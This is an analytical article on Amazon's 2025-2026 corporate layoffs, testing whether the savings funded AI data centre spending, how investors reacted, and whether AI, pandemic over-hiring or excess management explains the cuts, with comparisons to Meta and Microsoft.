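Even this assumes that Amazon does not spend the savings on other staff. In the second quarter it announced a $1 billion investment in AWS Forward Deployed Engineering, a team of AI engineers who work inside customers' organisations. At $250,000 each, $1 billion would pay 4,000 people for a year. Some of the money saved on recruiters and retail engineers may well be going to AI engineers rather than buildings or chips.

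### What Amazon did when it needed another $20 billion

If Amazon used job cuts to pay for data centres, the $20 billion it added to its spending forecast in July 2026 should have led to more cuts.

Amazon did cut more jobs, but far too few to pay for the spending increase. The rounds it announced between August and 1 December total about 2,400 jobs at most, counting each of the two rounds of "fewer than 1,000" as 1,000. At $250,000 a job, those cuts would save $600 million a year, or 3% of the increase. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, more than the 30,000 earlier cuts would save in six years.

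Amazon also spent $39.8 billion in the first half of 2026 on acquisitions, stakes in unlisted companies and similar items, more than the job cuts would save in five years. If Amazon had needed money for servers, it could have slowed those investments before cutting jobs, though it might have been reluctant to give up a stake in a fast-growing customer such as Anthropic.

The 2023 layoffs also show that Amazon can decide it has too many staff without facing a large construction bill, since its capital spending was falling at the time.

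### Savings compared with depreciation

Testing the profit argument requires an estimate of the yearly depreciation on $220 billion of purchases. Suppose Amazon writes off 60% of the money over five years, as it might for servers, and 40% over thirty years, as it might for buildings. Yearly depreciation would then be $26.4 billion on the servers and $2.9 billion on the buildings, or about $29 billion in total.

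Amazon's accounting uses more detailed lifetimes. At the end of 2025 it expected servers and networking equipment to last five to six years, heavy equipment ten to thirteen, and buildings up to forty. If 60% of the money went on servers lasting five and a half years, 15% on heavy equipment lasting eleven and a half, and 25% on buildings lasting forty, the yearly charge would be $28 billion. The exact lifetimes therefore make little difference to the total. The share spent on servers matters more. If it were 42%, the same as servers' share of the increase in Amazon's property in 2025, the original illustration would give only $23 billion.

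The actual figures are lower so far. Depreciation and amortisation rose from $52.8 billion in 2024 to $65.8 billion in 2025, and reached $75.2 billion in the year to June 2026, up $16.6 billion on the previous twelve months. These totals also cover video content and leased assets.

The table compares a full year's savings with the illustration, with the actual increase and with profit.

| Compared with | Saving of $4.5 billion | Saving of $7.5 billion | Saving of $10.5 billion |
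|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrated yearly depreciation on $220 billion ($29 billion) | 15% | 26% | 36% |
| Actual rise in depreciation and amortisation, year to June 2026 ($16.6 billion) | 27% | 45% | 63% |
| Operating income in 2025 ($80.0 billion) | 6% | 9% | 13% |

At $250,000 a job, the savings would offset nearly half of the latest yearly rise in depreciation. They would equal only about 1% of Amazon's 2025 operating expenses of $636.9 billion, but 9% of its operating income. Saunders's argument is therefore plausible, but 快科技's is not.

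Depreciation has actually risen by less than the illustrated charge because it lags behind spending, but the lag is already shrinking. In the second quarter of 2026, depreciation was $4.8 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $19 billion over a full year at that rate.

### When the savings reached profit

Amazon did not have a full year of savings from the job cuts in the twelve months when depreciation rose by that $16.6 billion. If savings began only when people left the payroll, the two large rounds saved about $1.9 billion by the end of June 2026, at $250,000 a job. Amazon recorded $2.5 billion of severance over the same twelve months, so the cuts would have slightly reduced profit in the first year. If the severance charge already included the 90 days of pay that most US staff received, the savings began earlier and the cuts would have slightly increased profit instead.

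The third quarter of 2026 was probably the first to include nearly all of the savings from the job cuts. Those savings would have been about $1.9 billion, or 0.9% of sales. Without them, Amazon's record operating margin of 13.9% would have been about 13.0%.

AWS's operating income rose by $6.4 billion over the year, from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, an increase more than three times as large as the quarter's estimated savings from the job cuts. Amazon charges most of the depreciation on its servers and other technology to AWS, so this increase came after AWS had absorbed most of the rise in depreciation.

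Savings from the job cuts, if visible at all, are easier to see in the shopping business. North America's operating income rose from $4.8 billion to $8.7 billion, but a legal settlement had reduced the earlier figure. Amazon said that figure would have been $7.3 billion without the settlement, which makes the underlying increase $1.4 billion. Lower corporate pay could explain some of that increase, as could the absence of severance costs, part of which Amazon had charged to North America a year earlier.

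Amazon's decision to shorten the expected life of some servers added $1.4 billion to depreciation and amortisation in 2025. Cutting about 5,600 jobs at $250,000 each would offset that. Making the change in the same year as job cuts is weak evidence that Amazon's main aim was not to protect reported profit, because a company has to use realistic lifetimes even when they reduce its profit.

### Savings recur, but so does the spending

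Amazon saves money from the job cuts every year but sets its capital spending year by year, so comparing a single year of each may seem unfair. Over five years, cutting 30,000 jobs at $250,000 each a year saves $37.5 billion, or 17% of the $220 billion planned for 2026.

Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, so the same savings would offset a smaller share of its depreciation. If it spent $304 billion, its third-quarter pace over a full year, that would add another $41 billion of yearly depreciation to the first $29 billion, under the same illustrative assumptions. Savings of $7.5 billion would then offset 11% of the total, down from 26%. To keep the percentage steady, Amazon would have to repeatedly make cuts on the scale of those in 2025 and early 2026, and its later rounds have been much smaller.

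The savings are better compared with interest, because both recur every year. At an interest rate of roughly 4.5%, about what Amazon appears to pay, savings of $7.5 billion a year would cover the interest on $167 billion of debt, which is nearly as much as Amazon's long-term debt at the end of September. They would not repay any of the debt itself.

This is the best case for Verdict's version of the claim, but Amazon could easily pay that interest without the cuts. Without $1.9 billion of savings, its third-quarter operating income would have been about fifteen times its interest bill instead of just over sixteen, a difference that would change few lenders' minds.

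### What Amazon has said about the savings

Jassy told analysts in October 2025 that the first large round of job cuts was "not really financially driven" and attributed it to the company's culture. On the same call, he said operating income would have been over $21 billion without the severance costs and the legal settlement, according to MarketBeat's transcript.

The chief executive's word alone would not settle the matter, because he has an obvious reason not to tell staff that he is dismissing them to buy chips. The cash figures support his account, but the profit figures leave more room for doubt, since savings worth 9% of operating income would be welcome whatever the original reason for the cuts. He also made his remark three months before the January round of cuts.

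Amazon has been more willing to discuss savings in the past. After it cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, its leaders explained on an earnings call where they would reinvest the money, as Burton and Confino reported in *Amazon cut 27,000 roles, including many in HR* (2023). This shows that Amazon's executives have publicly connected lower staff costs with investment, though it doesn't establish that the company made the cuts to obtain those savings.

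### Meta made the link openly

Meta's executives have said that its job cuts help pay for other investments, a link that Jassy denied at Amazon. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its staff, and leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled, according to NPR's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). In a memo to employees, chief people officer Janelle Gale wrote that the cuts were partly "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making" and called this "not an easy tradeoff". Fortune (2026) interpreted "other investments" as a reference to Meta's AI spending.

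Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, repeated the point on an earnings call the following week, saying that a leaner company would move faster "while also helping to offset the substantial investments we're making" (CFO Dive, 2026).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a staff meeting on 30 April that the company had "two major cost centers", computing infrastructure and people, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. If Meta invested more in one, he said, "that means we have less capital to allocate to the other". He also said that the job cuts had nothing to do with Meta's efforts to build AI agents that could do employees' work. The Next Web headlined its article *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*.

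Yet Meta's savings are as small relative to its capital spending as Amazon's. If each of the 8,000 jobs and 6,000 vacancies would have cost $250,000 a year, Meta saves $3.5 billion a year, or about 2.5% of its capital spending forecast for 2026. Meta's engineers may cost much more, but even at $500,000 each, the savings would be only 5% of the forecast.

Since the layoffs cannot pay for the data centres, Zuckerberg may mean that he sets one limit on costs across all departments, so that a larger budget for computing leaves less for staff. A company can cut jobs because of its capital spending even when the savings cover very little of that spending. The same could be true of Amazon, and calculating the savings cannot rule it out. A budget or an internal instruction that tied the number of jobs to the growth in spending would be better evidence.

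Later reports also cast doubt on whether capital spending was Meta's only reason for cutting jobs. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) described Project OT, under which Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%. Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs after its AI agents performed worse than expected. Internal documents described in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) show that employees had also rebelled against the plan.

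Meta seems to have planned at least some of the cuts on the assumption that AI would do the work. One reason it cancelled the second wave was that AI agents had disappointed, which would not have mattered if the cuts were purely to save money. Meta still had to pay for computing, and in October it raised the low end of its capital spending forecast. Zuckerberg's statement in April may still have been accurate for the first wave.

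### Microsoft and Oracle said less

Microsoft's leaders came closest to linking job cuts to capital spending in July 2025, when the company cut about 9,000 jobs, or 4% of its staff. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that capital spending of about $80 billion over the previous year had created pressure to reduce operating costs, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Addresses 'Enigma' of Layoffs*. Chief executive Satya Nadella was less direct. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that Microsoft was thriving "by every objective measure" and that its capital spending was at a record high, and he called the contrast with the layoffs the "enigma of success". He also wrote that total headcount was "relatively unchanged", which means Microsoft had been hiring too.

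By April 2026 Microsoft was giving a different reason. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told analysts that headcount had fallen over the past year and would fall again in the next financial year. She said the company was focused on "building high-performing teams that operate with pace and agility", CFO Dive reported. She did not present the reductions as a way to pay for AI, although on the same call she forecast more than $40 billion of capital spending for the quarter. Microsoft also expected a charge of about $900 million for a voluntary retirement programme, equal to roughly two days of capital spending at that rate.

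PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026) summarises a July Financial Times analysis that counted nearly 50,000 job cuts in 2026 at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft, about 6% of their corporate staff. Of the four, Oracle would have the strongest financial reason to cut jobs to pay for data centres, because its capital spending exceeded its revenue in the latest quarter. PYMNTS quotes no Oracle executive on why the company cut jobs.

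At $250,000 a job, the four companies would together save $12.5 billion a year. That is about 2% of what they now plan to spend on capital projects, so the savings come no closer to paying for the data centres across the industry than they do at Amazon.

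## How investors reacted to the spending and to the cuts

Amazon's share price provides little evidence that the job cuts, which save too little to pay for data centres, reassured shareholders that the company is watching its costs. The shares jumped in July 2026, when Amazon raised its spending forecast, and fell in October, when it kept the forecast unchanged. Both times, investors had far bigger news to consider than job cuts.

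### Share prices around the July and October results

Amazon publishes its results just after the New York stock market closes. Some trading continues into the evening, but with fewer buyers and sellers, so prices can swing widely. The first full day of trading after the results is the next day.

The table compares Amazon with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies.

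| Period | Amazon | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July, evening after the results | +9% | | |
| 31 July, during the day | +14% to +15% | Rose | Rose |
| 29 October, close, before the results | –4.3% | –0.3% | about –1.6% |
| 29 October, evening after the results | –5% to –7% | | |
| 30 October, close | –1.4% | –1.8% | –2.9% |
| 29 and 30 October combined, at the close | –5.7% | –2.1% | about –4% |

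Reports of the July reaction differ because they cover different times. CRN reported that shares rose 9% in the evening, to about $260. Bowman (2026), in *ii view*, reported a 15% gain while the market was still open the next day. Prior (2026), in *Amazon (NASDAQ: AMZN) Stock Price Surge Of Over 14%*, reported a rise of more than 14% on Friday.

The October reports differ for the same reason. Herrera wrote that the shares initially sank 5%, ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026) reported a fall of more than 6%, and Bishop's *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (2026) reported one of more than 7%. The shares recovered most of that loss by the next day's close. Amazon ended 30 October down 1.4%, a smaller fall than either index had, according to AP's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026), which gives no reason for the recovery.

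Amazon's larger fall came on 29 October, before it had published anything. The shares lost 4.3% in normal trading and closed at $243.79, according to 정 (2026) in *아마존, 실적 부진⋯AI 투자 부담에 시간외 주가 7% 급락*. The S&P 500 fell only 0.49% that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Nasdaq Leads the Selling* (2026), but AP's figures for the following day imply a fall of about 0.3%.

Amazon's shares closed at about $240 on 30 October. They had been at about $239 before the July results, so they had lost almost all of the July jump.

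### Why the shares rose when the forecast went up

Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast by $20 billion in July, to $220 billion, but the increase was less of a shock than it looked. Sapariya and colleagues found that analysts already expected $206.1 billion, about $14 billion less than the new forecast.

AWS's sales grew by 37%, against a forecast of 31%, and its operating income was 21.5% above forecasts. Amazon's total operating income was 15.6% above forecasts.

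Analysts then raised their forecasts for capital spending in 2026 by 7.7% and for operating income by 5%. They expected AWS's additional earnings to exceed the near-term cost of the new equipment. Sapariya and colleagues concluded that investors "appeared willing to look through" the higher spending because faster cloud growth made them more confident of a return on it.

Based on its earnings per share, Amazon had about 10.9 billion shares and was worth roughly $2.6 trillion before the results. The 14% rise in its share price added about $360 billion, eighteen times the $20 billion increase in planned spending. Investors were revising their view of what AWS would earn over many years, and the extra spending was a small part of that calculation.

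Investors had reacted less favorably in February, when Amazon's shares fell after it first announced the $200 billion plan. A higher spending forecast therefore does not always move the share price in the same direction.

### Why they fell when the forecast stayed the same

Amazon kept its capital spending forecast at $220 billion in October, but its third-quarter spending was about 50% higher than analysts' cash flow forecasts had implied. AP said the resulting $42.4 billion cash outflow over twelve months could worry investors more than the weak profit.

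Other parts of the results disappointed too:

| Measure | Amazon | Analysts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share, third quarter | $1.89 | $1.97 |
| Sales, third quarter | $201.9 billion | $202.2 billion |
| Advertising sales, third quarter | $19.6 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Forecast sales, fourth quarter | $240 billion to $247 billion | $244.2 billion |
| Forecast operating income, fourth quarter | $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion | Higher than Amazon's range, by Herrera's account |

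Herrera describes the advertisements on Amazon's site and app as a key source of profit, so the $1.2 billion advertising shortfall probably mattered more than an equal shortfall in sales of goods would have. The operating income forecast was also unwelcome because it covers the holiday season, Amazon's busiest time of year.

Some of the results were less bad than they looked. Online shopping sales grew by only 2%, but Amazon had held Prime Day, its annual sale, in the second quarter instead of the third. Operating income was $28.1 billion, above the $26.5 billion top of the range Amazon had forecast in July, so part of the earnings miss probably came from items outside its operations, such as interest, tax or investments.

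AWS grew even faster than Amazon had reported in July, and again beat expectations. But analysts had raised their estimates of its third-quarter sales by 4.7% after the July results, so strong growth was no longer much of a surprise.

Alphabet's results had also worried investors. On the evening of 28 October it reported weaker growth than analysts had expected and a larger outflow of cash, and the next day its shares fell by more than 12%, their worst day on record. Like Alphabet, Amazon sells cloud services and advertising and is spending heavily on data centres. Investors probably expected similar news from it, which would account for much of the 4.3% fall in Amazon's shares before its own results.

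The selling on 30 October spread well beyond Amazon. Intel fell 28.6% after a weak profit forecast, and technology companies in the S&P 500 fell 4.24% as a group, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026). AP also reported concern that high interest rates would slow the building of data centres. Amazon's 1.4% fall that day is therefore weak evidence of how investors viewed Amazon in particular.

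### What analysts said about the spending

Oliver Pursche of Wealthspire Advisors said the issue that week was whether and how soon AI investment would pay off, according to 凤凰网's *美股10月收官大跌* (2026). He said companies that met very high expectations had done well, while investors were punishing those that fell short. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, told clients that AI shares were leaving the "hopes and dreams phase" for a "'show me' phase", but neither man was talking about staff costs.

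Analysts who follow Amazon were overwhelmingly positive before the October results. Google's summary of their ratings showed 39 recommending the shares, two neutral and none advising clients to sell. Their average 12-month price target was $331. In late September, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein had a target of $320, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo $338 and Jeffrey Wlodarczak of Pivotal Research $333. These targets show that the analysts were comfortable with the $220 billion plan, which was already public, but they date from a month before Amazon reported its cash outflow.

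Bowman, an analyst at the British investment platform interactive investor, came closest to crediting the job cuts. In July he warned that returns on the $220 billion were "not guaranteed", but he counted management's attention to costs in Amazon's favour and said it had previously included job losses. His short closing list of positives included Amazon's position in online retailing and its AI investments, but not its attention to costs. He also reported that Morgan Stanley still rated Amazon a "top pick".

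On the July call, analysts asked about contract prices, construction, AI margins and funding. Other analysts may have asked about headcount, but these questions did not. The cuts came up on the October 2025 call, when Jassy played down any financial motive for them.

### What investors want to know about 2027

Before the October results, investors were looking for signals about Amazon's 2027 spending, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). They learned only that spending would rise significantly.

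Fund managers had expected Amazon to spend between $320 billion and $375 billion in 2027, 45% to 70% more than in 2026. That range spans $55 billion, more than seven years of savings from the 30,000 job cuts at $250,000 a job per year. If Amazon's main aim were to calm worries about the spending, it could do far more by publishing a forecast for 2027 than by dismissing another thousand people.

A forecast at or above the top of the range might also frighten investors. Amazon could reasonably prefer to wait until its plans are firmer.

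### Why one day's price cannot isolate a job cut

The share prices above cover only the days around Amazon's results, not the days when it announced job cuts, so they cannot show whether investors welcomed any of the cuts. Even exact prices would be little help in judging the reaction to the recent small rounds.

Cutting 1,000 jobs at $250,000 each saves $250 million a year, or 0.3% of Amazon's 2025 operating income of $80.0 billion. If investors value savings on wages the same as the rest of operating income, the cuts should raise the share price by at most 0.3%. On 29 October, before Amazon had published any figures, its shares fell by fourteen times that percentage.

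Comparing Amazon with an index removes some of this noise. The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October and did not rise again until 9 October, judging by Altoona Mirror's *Street finishes record week with gains, others indecisive* (2026). A small fall in Amazon's shares on 7 or 8 October might therefore have been unrelated to the cuts in Stores. However, the comparison cannot remove the effect of news that affects Amazon alone. The cuts on 1 December came as AWS's annual conference began, Betz reported, and Amazon announced its $13 billion convertible bond sale the next day.

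The effect of the two large rounds on the share price should be easier to detect. By the same calculation, 14,000 job cuts could lift the shares by about 4% and 16,000 by about 5%. These estimates assume the news came as a complete surprise, but press reports or rumours preceded both rounds, and investors who believed them could have bought shares before the announcements.

A shareholder might welcome the savings from job cuts but also take the cuts as a sign that Amazon expects weaker sales, and the share price would reflect both reactions. Even a clear rise in the shares would show only that investors liked the cuts, not that Amazon made them to please investors.

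### Did Amazon intend the cuts as a signal?

The timing of the cuts offers some support for the claim. At least four of the eleven rounds since October 2025 came in the eight days before quarterly results: those of 28 October 2025, 28 January, 22 July and 28 October 2026. Those eight-day periods make up about 9% of the year, so about one of the eleven rounds would fall in them by chance. But eleven is a small number, and it is easy to find a window that fits once the dates are known.

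The first of those dates also has a more mundane explanation. Amazon had to explain a large severance charge when it reported its results on 30 October 2025, so it needed to tell staff about the cuts before then.

Amazon's statements about the cuts fit the claim less well. A company that wanted to impress shareholders with its discipline would have reason to publish the number of jobs cut and the money saved. Amazon gave job totals for the two large rounds but not for the October or December 2026 rounds, which it described as small. It gave no overall figure for the savings. Meta, by contrast, told investors on an earnings call that a leaner workforce would help offset its investments.

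If Amazon meant the October 2026 cuts to reassure shareholders, the shareholders' main worry may not have been the data centres. The cuts fell mostly in Stores. After the July results, analysts had already lowered their forecast for North America's third-quarter operating income by 9.8% and become more optimistic about AWS.

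## Whether AI, over-hiring or excess management explains the cuts

Amazon's leaders have blamed the job cuts on too many layers of management and on hiring too fast during the pandemic. They have mostly denied that AI was the reason. Some evidence supports both explanations, and less supports the idea that AI replaced the people who lost their jobs. But neither explanation covers all the cuts, and Amazon's first memo about them mentioned AI.

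### What Amazon's leaders have said

In a June 2025 memo to staff, which Amazon published, Jassy wrote that AI would mean fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds. This was four months before the first large round of cuts. He said the overall effect was hard to predict, but expected that "in the next few years" it would "reduce our total corporate workforce", though he gave no number. In much of the rest of the memo, he urged employees to use AI and to work out "how to get more done with scrappier teams".

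Galetti gave a different main reason when the cuts came. Her memo of 28 October 2025, also published by Amazon, described them as a continuation of Jassy's efforts to remove layers and bureaucracy, and a way to move resources to Amazon's "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She wrote that AI was letting companies "innovate much faster than ever before", so Amazon needed "fewer layers and more ownership".

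Galetti's argument is about speed. She did not write that AI would do the work of the 14,000 people, although CRN's headline gave "AI" innovation as Amazon's reason for the cuts.

Two days later Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked Jassy whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep headcount roughly flat. According to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Jassy replied that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He attributed them to culture. A company that grows quickly, he said, ends up with more people and more layers, and the extra layers take decisions away from the people doing the work and slow even decisions that the company could easily reverse.

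Galetti's January 2026 memo, in the version Amazon published, repeated the points about layers, ownership and bureaucracy. It did not mention AI.

In a Fox News interview on 7 October 2026, the day Amazon confirmed the cuts in Stores, Bret Baier asked Bezos about the earlier reductions. Bezos attributed them to Amazon's rapid expansion during the pandemic (Mullick, 2026, *Jeff Bezos says AI could enable three-day workweeks*). He also disagreed with forecasts of widespread job losses from AI. He expects a shortage of workers instead, because he thinks many families will need only one income (Fore, 2026, *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households are on*). Even if he is right about the whole economy, that forecast doesn't explain why Amazon cut these jobs.

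Amazon's statements on the latest rounds have been brief. A spokesperson commenting to Reuters on the October 2026 cuts mentioned only the structure of Stores, not the pandemic or AI. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) reports that in December Amazon denied AI was behind the cuts.

### Where these accounts agree and conflict

Jassy's and Bezos's explanations mostly agree, since fast growth can leave a company with too many employees and too many managers at once. They differ on the period. Bezos blamed the pandemic, while Jassy spoke of several years of growth without mentioning the pandemic.

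Jassy's two statements about AI also conflict less than they appear to. In June 2025 he was forecasting the next few years, and in October he was describing cuts he had just made. His denial, "not right now, at least," applied to October 2025 and not to the cuts Amazon made a year later, when its AI tools were much better.

Galetti's memo is harder to reconcile with Jassy's claim that the cuts were "not really financially driven". Moving resources from one group of employees to a company's biggest bets is a financial decision, even if total spending stays the same. California Insider said Jassy had led an aggressive cost-cutting drive since becoming chief executive in 2021.

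### Did Amazon hire too many people?

The best test of Bezos's explanation would compare Amazon's current corporate headcount with its pre-pandemic level and its peak. Amazon does not regularly publish corporate headcount, and the total headcount in its annual reports is mostly warehouse and delivery staff.

| End of year | Employees | Sales per employee that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 798,000 | $352,000 |
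| 2020 | 1,298,000 | $297,000 |
| 2021 | 1,608,000 | $292,000 |
| 2023 | 1,525,000 | $377,000 |
| 2025 | 1,576,000 | $455,000 |

Amazon doubled its workforce in two years while sales grew by 67%, so sales per employee fell by 17%. That looks like over-hiring. By 2023, sales per employee were above their 2019 level, although higher prices account for part of the recovery.

快科技 found a much smaller increase in staff, about 21% over five years, because it started from the 2020 figure. Amazon had already added 500,000 people by the end of that year.

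Fortune (2022) reported that Amazon was adding as many as 1,400 people a day at one point in the pandemic. Over a full year that would be about 511,000 people, close to the actual increase in 2020. Most of these hires must have gone to warehouses and delivery, since the whole corporate workforce was smaller than 511,000 even in 2025. Fortune also quoted Jassy as saying "We knew we might be overbuilding", but he had just been talking about infrastructure, so the remark is weak evidence about office jobs.

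The few figures for corporate headcount raise a different problem for Bezos. Reuters put Amazon's corporate staff at roughly 300,000 in January 2023, and the usual figure for October 2025 is 350,000. If both are right, Amazon added about 50,000 corporate employees after the lockdowns had ended and after it had begun cutting the 27,000 jobs of 2022 and 2023. It may still have over-hired, but the pandemic would be a poor explanation. However, both figures are round estimates and may cover different groups of employees.

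The two large rounds of cuts would have left Amazon with about 320,000 corporate employees, before counting new hires. On these figures, that is still more than it had in January 2023.

The delay does not disprove Bezos's account. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) described a "hiring hangover" across the technology industry, in which companies were still slowly correcting their hiring from coming out of the pandemic. A company may keep a project and its staff for years before admitting that the project was a mistake.

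Bezos was also partly criticising himself, since he was chief executive until July 2021, by which time much of the pandemic hiring had happened. That makes his admission somewhat more believable, although few people would blame him harshly for misjudging a pandemic.

### Did Amazon have too many managers?

Jassy was complaining about layers of management long before the cuts. In September 2024 he told Amazon's main organisations to raise the ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. The human resources trade publication HR Dive treats the 30,000 job cuts as a result of that push.

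Under such a policy, managers should make up a larger share of the people dismissed than of the original staff. Suppose a company has 100 managers and 700 other employees. If it cuts both groups by 8.6%, the rate at which Amazon cut its corporate staff, it still has seven other employees for each manager. To raise that ratio by 15% with the same total cut, it has to dismiss about 19 managers and 50 other employees. Managers would then be 28% of the people dismissed, compared with 12.5% of the original staff.

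About 22% of the jobs Amazon cut in Washington state in October 2025 had manager-level titles. That would be disproportionate if managers were 12.5% of Amazon's staff there, but Amazon has not published the actual share. The 22% may also include people with "manager" in their title who supervised nobody.

News reports made stronger claims. *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the October cuts mostly affected middle managers. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) called Amazon the latest company to target managers. The Washington notices don't support the claim that the cuts mostly affected managers, because they list more software engineers than people with manager-level titles. But the notices cover only 15% of the two large rounds, and the pattern may have been different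 elsewhere.

The layoffs of engineers also count against Jassy's explanation. If a company dismisses engineers and keeps their managers, each manager supervises fewer people, which is the opposite of what he asked for. Amazon could avoid this by closing whole teams, but that would cut the teams' work as well as a layer of management.

Excess management is also a weak explanation for the cuts of 28 October 2026 in devices and services, a separate round from the one in Stores three weeks earlier. Prokerala reported that most of the people who lost their jobs in devices and services were software developers. Excess management may still explain part of the two large rounds.

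### What replacement by AI would require

The claim that AI replaced the people Amazon dismissed makes sense only if their tasks still need doing, AI now does those tasks, and Amazon needs fewer people as a result.

Layoffs that fail one of these conditions are easy to find. If Amazon closes a project, AI has not taken over anyone's work. If the remaining staff divide up a dismissed colleague's tasks, people are still doing the work. If AI makes engineers faster and Amazon uses the extra time to build more software, AI is doing some of the work, but Amazon doesn't need fewer engineers.

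#### Software engineering

The best evidence that Amazon uses AI for real work comes from software engineering. In June 2024 Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, suggested that most developers might no longer be coding in two years. Two years later, in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, he told Casey Newton that Amazon was "close". He said most of its engineers no longer wrote code line by line, though some kinds of code were still written mostly by people.

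That doesn't mean Amazon needs proportionately fewer engineers. Garman said the teams furthest ahead with AI now spend the smallest share of their time coding. They spend more time deciding what to build and "babysitting deployments", or watching over new software as it goes into use. Amazon has not yet fully automated that monitoring.

Suppose an engineer used to spend 40% of the week writing code, and AI now does three-quarters of that, saving 30% of the week. Amazon could then produce the same software with 30% fewer engineers, or about 43% more software with the same number. These percentages are assumptions, not Amazon's figures. Garman expects people to move on to new work. He sells coding tools, so he has a reason to be optimistic about them, but his prediction is at least consistent with how companies have often used cheaper software.

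The timing also matters, because Garman was speaking five months after the second large round of cuts. On the October 2025 call, Jassy said that customers had saved 700,000 hours of work that year with Transform, Amazon's AI tool for updating old software, which he equated to a year's work by 335 developers. That saving, across all of the tool's customers, was about half the number of software engineers on Amazon's Washington layoff list that month. Amazon's own staff may have saved far more with other tools, but Jassy gave no figure for that.

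Figures on how much employees used AI would not settle the question either. Newton cited a Financial Times report that some Amazon employees had run unnecessary tasks on Meshclaw, an internal platform for AI agents, to rank higher on leaderboards of AI use. Amazon removed the leaderboards, and Garman said the company had been measuring the wrong thing.

#### Customer service

Customer service is probably the most plausible case of AI replacing workers. Jassy wrote in a June 2025 memo that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI. Sixteen months later, customer service was among the teams that lost jobs, Bishop reported. Customers presumably still needed help with their orders, so the work as a whole must have continued.

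But the people Amazon dismissed may not have been answering customers' questions. Corporate staff in customer service may instead write policies, build tools or supervise contractors. Amazon also has not said how many enquiries the new chatbot resolves without a person, or whether the company moved any of the work to other offices or outside companies. Without those facts, the link between the chatbot and the cuts is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

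#### Recruiting and seller support

In April 2026, AWS launched Amazon Connect Talent, an AI recruiter that schedules and conducts voice interviews on its own. Newton asked Garman whether this came close to automating a whole job. Garman replied that Amazon wanted its recruiters to spend their time finding good candidates and helping them, and that AI "absolutely is automating away jobs and replacing them with new things to do".

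Amazon had dismissed many of its recruiters six months before the launch. It may have been using the software internally by then, but a company that plans to employ fewer office staff needs fewer recruiters anyway. The launch came before the December 2026 cuts, which affected human resources, according to EconoTimes. Amazon has not said whether those cuts included recruiters.

There is even less evidence about AI's effect on seller support. Nearly 500,000 outside merchants were using Amazon's AI tools to create product pages in June 2025, and more than 1.3 million had used them by October. Merchants normally write their own pages, so the tools mainly save work for them rather than for Amazon's staff. Better pages might lead to fewer questions for Amazon's support teams, but I have seen no figures showing this.

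#### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

AI could also have caused cuts without yet doing any of the work. A company that expects AI to take over some tasks in two years may stop filling those jobs now, or dismiss people early and have the remaining staff cover their work. Meta appears to have done something like this. Jassy's forecast in June 2025 makes it a serious possibility at Amazon, and Galetti's point that AI required a leaner company is similar.

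This version is very hard to test from outside, because in the short run it looks the same as an ordinary reorganisation. The best sign that Amazon had cut too early would be rehiring for the same jobs.

### The approaches to former employees

Business Insider's report in September 2026 that Amazon was approaching former employees, including some it had laid off, drew on recruiters' emails. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes them in detail. In August, recruiters for the AWS division that builds AI agents had written to former staff with experience in AI and machine learning. Swami Sivasubramanian runs that division, and one recruiter called the effort "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative". ("Boomerang" is recruiters' slang for an employee who comes back.)

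A recruiter for the AWS finance department also offered one former employee a shortened interview process and asked whether that person had left because of the rule on working from the office.

Amazon's spokesperson, Haley Silva, said that rehiring former employees was a long-standing practice across the company and not a new programme for AI or cloud computing. What Ian Wilson, an AWS human resources executive, told staff in 2023 gives this some support. He said that many people affected by layoffs could still be rehired, and that Amazon should think about how to approach those who wanted to return. Across the United States, 35% of new hires in March 2025 were returning to a former employer, according to payroll data from ADP.

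Amazon's emails to former employees don't show that it regretted the layoffs, although accounts such as *Amazon cuts jobs, then turns to former employees for help* (Ramesh, 2026) made it sound that way. Recruiters were filling current vacancies, and some of the people they contacted had left by choice. *Amazon reaches out to former workers for AI, cloud jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) described the recruiters' effort as aimed at former AI and machine learning staff. Amazon could want more of those people without wanting to bring back the recruiters, marketers and retail engineers it dismissed.

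The emails are evidence against the simplest AI explanation, that Amazon needs fewer and fewer technical staff. They fit Galetti's explanation fairly well, because she wrote that Amazon would cut jobs in some areas and hire in others. The email about a finance job is more interesting, because people often expect AI to take over that kind of office work. But it is one email to one person, and Amazon has not said how many former employees it has rehired.

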